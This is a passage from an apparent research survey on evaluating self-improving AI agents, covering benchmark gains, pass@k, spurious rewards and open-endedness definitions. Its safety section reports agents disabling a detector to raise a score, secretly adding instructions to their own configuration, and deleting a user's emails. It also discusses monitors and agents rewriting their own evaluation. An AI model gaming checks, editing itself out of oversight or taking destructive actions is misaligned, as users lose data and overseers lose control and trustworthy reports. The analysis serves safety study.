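On Terminal-Bench, more specific goals went with better results. The agent solved 11 tasks before any changes, 8 after the open run, 13 after the run aimed at tool use and 16 after the run aimed at the benchmark itself. This pattern did not hold on SimpleQA, where naming knowledge as the goal raised the score by 6 points but targeting the benchmark lowered it by more than 16. On AIME, the runs aimed at tool use and knowledge both did better than the run aimed at AIME.

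Qu and colleagues report only one run for each goal, so much of the ordering could come from luck in which changes the agent tried. Small differences on AIME are especially weak evidence, because the open run's gain of 3.3 points is equivalent to one problem, or three more correct answers in 90 attempts. The SimpleQA drop is too large to explain by random variation in the answers, but a second run might not repeat it.

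One likely reason benchmark feedback did not prevent the drop is that it did not affect which versions the system accepted. A controller outside the agent's reach checked only that each new version worked. The agent could use the feedback to guide its edits, but the controller did not use it to reject bad ones. By contrast, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which Ren and colleagues describe, undid self-modifications that did not lead to faster long-term gains in reward.

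Agents given broad goals also lost other skills. The knowledge run is the study's best example of repeated self-improvement. A scaffold change raised SimpleQA from 82.0% to 85.0%, and the new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Over the same run, its GPQA score fell by 12 points and it solved fewer than half as many Terminal-Bench tasks. The instructions in every run told the agent to preserve its other capabilities, but the system did not enforce this.

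Having a stronger model edit the agent did not solve the problem. Qu and colleagues repeated the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra making the changes to the Qwen agent. With Terminal-Bench as the target, the agent finished at 13.5% with Sol and 6.7% with Astra, below the 18.0% it reached by editing itself. In the runs with an open goal or a named skill, the stronger models stopped early, using at most 7 of the 30 hours available, while the Qwen agent used about 25 to 29.

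The open goal was an instruction from a person, and the agent received no reward for making unusual changes. It relied on what its model had already learned about useful skills. It also wrote its own tests, whereas a novelty search needs only a measure of difference. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how novelty rewards would compare with benchmarks in self-editing agents.

### The safety dispute

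An open search and a fixed target raise different safety concerns. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended search is hard to control because its designers influence the results only indirectly. They choose the incentives for the search as a whole, but the agents it produces may acquire quite different ones. Evolution, for example, favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

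They see some benefit in this gap, since much of what people value, including art and justice, came from pursuing more than reproduction. They also describe the opposite danger, in which a powerful system tied to a slightly wrong objective pursues it to disastrous extremes. They consider it an open question whether designers can keep a search creative while controlling what it produces.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) takes the stronger position that developers must address the risks of these agents before deploying them. It argues that if a system keeps producing things that are harder to predict, a safety test passed today may not apply to what it produces later. It also argues that such systems are hard to reproduce, which makes it difficult to trace a harmful result to its cause.

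The argument shows that a one-time test is not enough, but unpredictable results are not necessarily harmful. In one of the paper's examples, an agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. This is poor evidence about open-ended search because the agent was pursuing an assigned task. In a more relevant example, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

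Sheth and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting what the system will do. The agent that deleted the markers shows the limits of such predictions. Anyone could have predicted that the search would favour high scores, but not that an agent would get one by disabling the detector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that edits chosen only for benchmark performance could introduce security flaws or other unwanted behaviour, which repeated rounds could amplify.

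A benchmark score also does not reflect what the benchmark leaves out. For example, the best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cost more to run than the original agent, but the score did not penalise this. The losses in RSI-Env are consistent with this concern, but they also occurred under the open goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) lists gaming among the risks of open-ended systems, so the problem is not limited to fixed targets.

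The proposed safeguards for open-ended search mostly limit where it can go:

- *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* treats it as an aggressive form of exploration and suggests borrowing methods from reinforcement learning that avoid dangerous actions or penalise large side effects.
- Sheth and colleagues propose limits on how much each product may differ from the last, human approval of what enters the next round, and safety tests that continue as the system changes. Cheap monitors would screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers.
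- Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running copies of a search from the same intermediate point to see how far they diverge. They also propose benchmarks for safe exploration, such as finding as many robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

Some of these safeguards reduce the benefit they are meant to protect. A tight limit on differences would block the surprising discoveries that justify an open search, and human approval becomes slow and expensive when a system produces thousands of candidates. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations, because nobody had tested most of these ideas.

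The main safeguards for systems with a fixed target protect the measurement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change so people could trace and reverse it. They also suggest evaluating safety as well and keeping an uneditable component that can halt the rest of the system. The hyperagent experiments used the test tasks only at the end, which keeps agents from tuning themselves to those tasks but not from gaming the training score.

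RSI-Env suggests a further safeguard: rejecting any version that loses too much ability on a separate set of tests. Preserving other skills would then be a condition of acceptance, not just an instruction. The safeguard would protect only the skills tested, and agents could learn to game those tests too if they saw the results often enough.

Keeping the evaluation and parent selection fixed conflicts with the aim of making every part of a system improvable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues regard this restriction as good for safety but also as a limit on self-improvement, and they propose letting future hyperagents edit both. So far they have reported preliminary experiments on parent selection but not on evaluation. If agents could also rewrite the evaluation, changing the test to raise the score would be an ordinary self-edit, and the benchmark would no longer be an external anchor.

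## How can one tell whether a self-improving system has improved?

A rise in a system's own objective does not by itself show that the system has improved. In some of Pu and colleagues' runs without a filter, solvers' repeated answers to the same question came to agree almost perfectly, though nearly all of them were wrong.

A higher score on the benchmark that guided the training is weak evidence of improvement, because choosing the highest-scoring version favors lucky versions as well as better ones. Suppose a search produces 20 versions of an agent, each of which would solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and tests each version on its own random sample of 50 tasks. The scores will scatter around 40% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 53% on average. On a new random sample, that version would average about 40%. Such luck may partly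 explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 percentage points on the Polyglot tasks that guided its search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark.

A system can sometimes detect that its internal score no longer tracks improvement. The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes A-Evolve-Training, which ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. Partway through, new candidates set records on the system's development score but did no better on the external target. The system then began to count a high development score against a candidate. It could do this only because it had an external result to compare with.

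### Six checks on a reported gain

Held-out problems should not be used to train a system or to choose which version to test. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. They removed training problems that duplicated questions from the 2022 and 2023 AIME competitions, which were part of their test, and used a separate validation set to choose the final version.

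The original model's training data is harder to control. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 from 60% of their text, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using problems written after a model's training data ends avoids the risk that the model was trained on them.

A narrow change, such as learning to put answers in the required format, can raise a system's score even on new problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that formatting accounted for most of the effect of short training. Gains in a domain that the system never practised are better evidence of improvement, although a formatting habit can transfer too. Absolute Zero practised only on programs, so its gains in mathematics are more informative than its gains in coding.

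Researchers also need to check for lost abilities. In RSI-Env, science skills declined while factual knowledge improved. A September 2026 survey, also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, treats retaining abilities as a separate criterion, alongside gains on tasks and improvements in how the system updates itself.

A fair comparison gives the original system as much computing power as the improved one. The July survey cites a comparison of 34 ways to spend extra computation on each answer. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, and it required about 20 times the computation. If the improved system makes 20 attempts at each task, the original should also get 20.

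The baseline should also include simple changes to the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that their trained model began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the original model to start with that word raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training, which brought accuracy to 19.3%.

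Several runs are necessary because even repeated tests of an unchanged model give different scores. Across Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiments, the original model's accuracy on the same 120 AIME problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%. Repeating the training adds more variation, and many of the self-play results discussed earlier come from a single run.

Finally, a run has to last long enough to show any decline. R-Zero's scores peaked at the third iteration, so a two-iteration experiment would have shown only improvement. Fitting a ceiling to the scores doesn't solve this, because the curve Bailey and colleagues used levels off but cannot fall. Tracking the variety of tasks, for instance with the Vendi score, can reveal trouble while the reward is still rising.

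### What pass@k measures

Many of these comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

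Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. The fraction is the share of groups of k in which every attempt is wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

A simpler method would calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, from the observed success rate of 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its result is too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

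Now consider a test of 100 problems. System A solves 40 of them with probability 0.9 each, system B solves 70 with probability 0.4 each, and neither ever solves the rest. The expected number solved within k attempts is 40(1 − 0.1ᵏ) for A and 70(1 − 0.6ᵏ) for B:

| k | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 60.9 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 70.0 |

System A is better for someone who needs a single answer and can't check it. System B is better for someone with a proof checker or a set of tests, because a high pass@k helps only when there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. If training turned B into A, pass@1 would rise by 8 points and pass@16 would fall by 30, so anyone who looked only at pass@1 would conclude that the system had improved.

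Comparisons at large k need care. The best temperature, the setting that controls how much attempts vary, depends on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A correct lucky guess also becomes more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts.

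### New abilities or sharper ones?

The change from system B to system A is an exaggerated version of what Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

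Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Making the trained model's answers more random didn't close the gap at large k. However, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its pass@k at every k tested. Those solutions show how to solve a problem, whereas a verifiable reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded.

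*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* offers similar evidence. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the original model attempted each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. This was an easy test, because the original model's average success rate on those problems was already 23.5%. The paper also concludes that longer training modestly improves reasoning.

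By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine steps a model already performs into longer solutions that the original model lacked. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which trained models produced solutions that the original models did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says that reinforcement learning usually fails to produce such solutions because models receive no reward on problems they don't solve. SOAR and self-guided self-play try to address this by using easier problems.

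In the experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended models' existing skills to harder problems but did not create a new kind of reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, some models were taught to reason only forward from the given facts, some only backward from the goal, and some both ways. Reinforcement learning extended the skills of the single-strategy models from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward, and none of them developed the missing strategy. Models that had learned both strategies did better because reinforcement learning taught them which to use.

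Zhang, Lu and colleagues' AIME results show why pass@k alone can't settle the dispute. Besides the original and trained models, they tested a hybrid. The original model writes most of the answer, but wherever the two models would pick different words as most likely, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. This affects only about 4% of the text. The table gives pass@k as a percentage:

| k | Original | Trained | Hybrid |
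|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The original model catches up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid solves more problems than the trained model, so training taught choices whose benefit is not visible in the trained model's own curve. The hybrid's lead over the original model could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so the comparison matches the number of attempts but not the computing power.

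Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability, so under the strictest definition no training could add an ability. It is more useful to ask what a model can solve within a set number of attempts. If the limit is a hundred, a model that goes from solving a problem once in 100,000 attempts to once in ten has gained an ability. By that standard, the evidence suggests that ordinary training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve within the limit, at least for the sizes tested, up to 32 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for much longer training and for curricula that keep adding problems within the model's reach.

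### Improvement from random rewards

A random reward is a useful control for all these gains. If a model improves just as much when a coin toss decides its reward, the improvement did not come from what the real objective measures. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose with every one:

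| A response earns 1 if | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. It had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

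These results weaken the evidence for any method tested only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues repeated test-time training by majority vote on other model families and often found no gain, although Zuo and colleagues had reported improvements for a Llama model.

A coin toss favours no answer on average, so the gain needs another explanation. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how much one training step can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. After training on the random rewards,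 the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%.

Writing code more often cannot explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, even writing code every time would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, which accounts for 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping. They calculate that its bias is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it, though clipping does make the model more certain. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and explain that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who are more sceptical and attribute the reported gains to quirks of the training method and the evaluation.

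One possible quirk is a misleadingly low starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues themselves report that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. The initial 49.4% therefore understated what the model could already do. Another possible quirk is that the model had memorised test problems, since *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model had not seen.

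Memorisation is not the whole story either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used two versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of general training and one from shortly after the switch to more carefully selected data. Both versions trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each:

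| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the responses can't be the only factor. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with random rewards can reveal abilities that a model has but does not yet use. The averages support this less strongly than the best runs do. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are correct, but picking the best of 16 runs by accuracy uses the correct answers. The table also gives a strong reason to repeat experiments, since a researcher who happened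 to get only the 80.0% run would have reported a gain of 66.5 points.

### Judging a system with no target

Some systems have no fixed set of problems on which to measure progress. Edward Hughes and colleagues propose a standard for them in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's error on artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E be the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

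- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[L(t, T′)] > E[L(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something less predictable is still to come.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[L(t′, T)] < E[L(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always makes artifact T easier to predict.

Here is an invented example of an observer's errors:

| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 20 | Error on artifact 30 | Error on artifact 40 |
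|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Novelty means that the errors rise from left to right, and learnability means that they fall from top to bottom. A television showing static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned how the static is distributed. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it remains novel but fails the learnability condition, because the old channels don't help to predict the next one. Sigaud and colleagues require only that the observer keep finding novelty, so their definition doesn't explicitly exclude such cases.

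Choosing the observer and what counts as an error brings back an outside standard. In Hughes and colleagues' example, aircraft designs are novel but not learnable to a mouse, open-ended to an engineering student, and learnable but not novel to an alien who already knows far more about aircraft. They give priority to human observers because the aim is to produce things people value. They also require the error measure to be fixed before the observer knows anything about the system. If the system's own model were the observer, the measure would be intrinsic under the hidden-outside test and would resemble learning progress.

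Meeting the definition also does not show that a system's output is useful. An observer who measured only how well they could predict a theorem's wording might judge a series of ever more elaborate theorems open-ended even if nobody had a use for them. No experiment can confirm that novelty will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow for open-endedness over a limited period. They cite AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month.

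Enhanced POET, the 2020 successor to the system that evolves obstacle courses and agents together, uses a simpler measure, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A new course counts only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for every agent produced so far in the run, and if an agent in the system later solves it. The count therefore excludes impossible courses and repeats of those that earlier agents had mastered. It levels off when the system stops producing new courses that it can eventually solve.

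People still set the standard here by choosing the simulator, the scores that mark a course as too easy or too hard, and the score that counts as solving it. Lowering that last score would raise the count of solved courses without making any agent more capable. The count also weights every course equally, so it measures whether the system keeps inventing courses rather than whether the skills are useful elsewhere.

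### Who validates the improvement

The July 2026 survey examined 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted the systems partly by who or what confirms that a change is an improvement. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal evaluates each change while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

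Nearly all the papers fall into the middle group, and closed loops are rare, especially among systems that carry out AI research. So in most published work, people still control which version to keep or deploy, even when they no longer grade answers. According to the survey, a closed loop is most consequential when the system also rewrites its own standard of success. The survey is limited as a census because one person checked the classification, 74% of the papers appeared in 2026, and it could not include unpublished work inside companies.

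The survey also ranks proof checkers as the most reliable automatic signal, followed by program tests, trained judges, and finally a model's own confidence or agreement. It finds that systems with more reliable signals have generally improved themselves more, but describes this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. In one study it cites, models criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in their revisions fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

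Even an outside judge can score work too highly if it sees only the finished product. In ResearchArena, another study in the survey, coding agents carried out whole research projects. Automated reviewers that read only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading machine learning conference. Those scores were too high, according to both a human assessment and reviews that also examined the code and results.

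Neither survey finds evidence that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The September survey concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. To demonstrate acceleration, researchers would have to show that later rounds bring larger gains from the same resources, measured on tests the system has not influenced. According to the July survey, researchers also have no established way to show that a training loop is not improving itself beyond an agreed limit, which matters for regulation.
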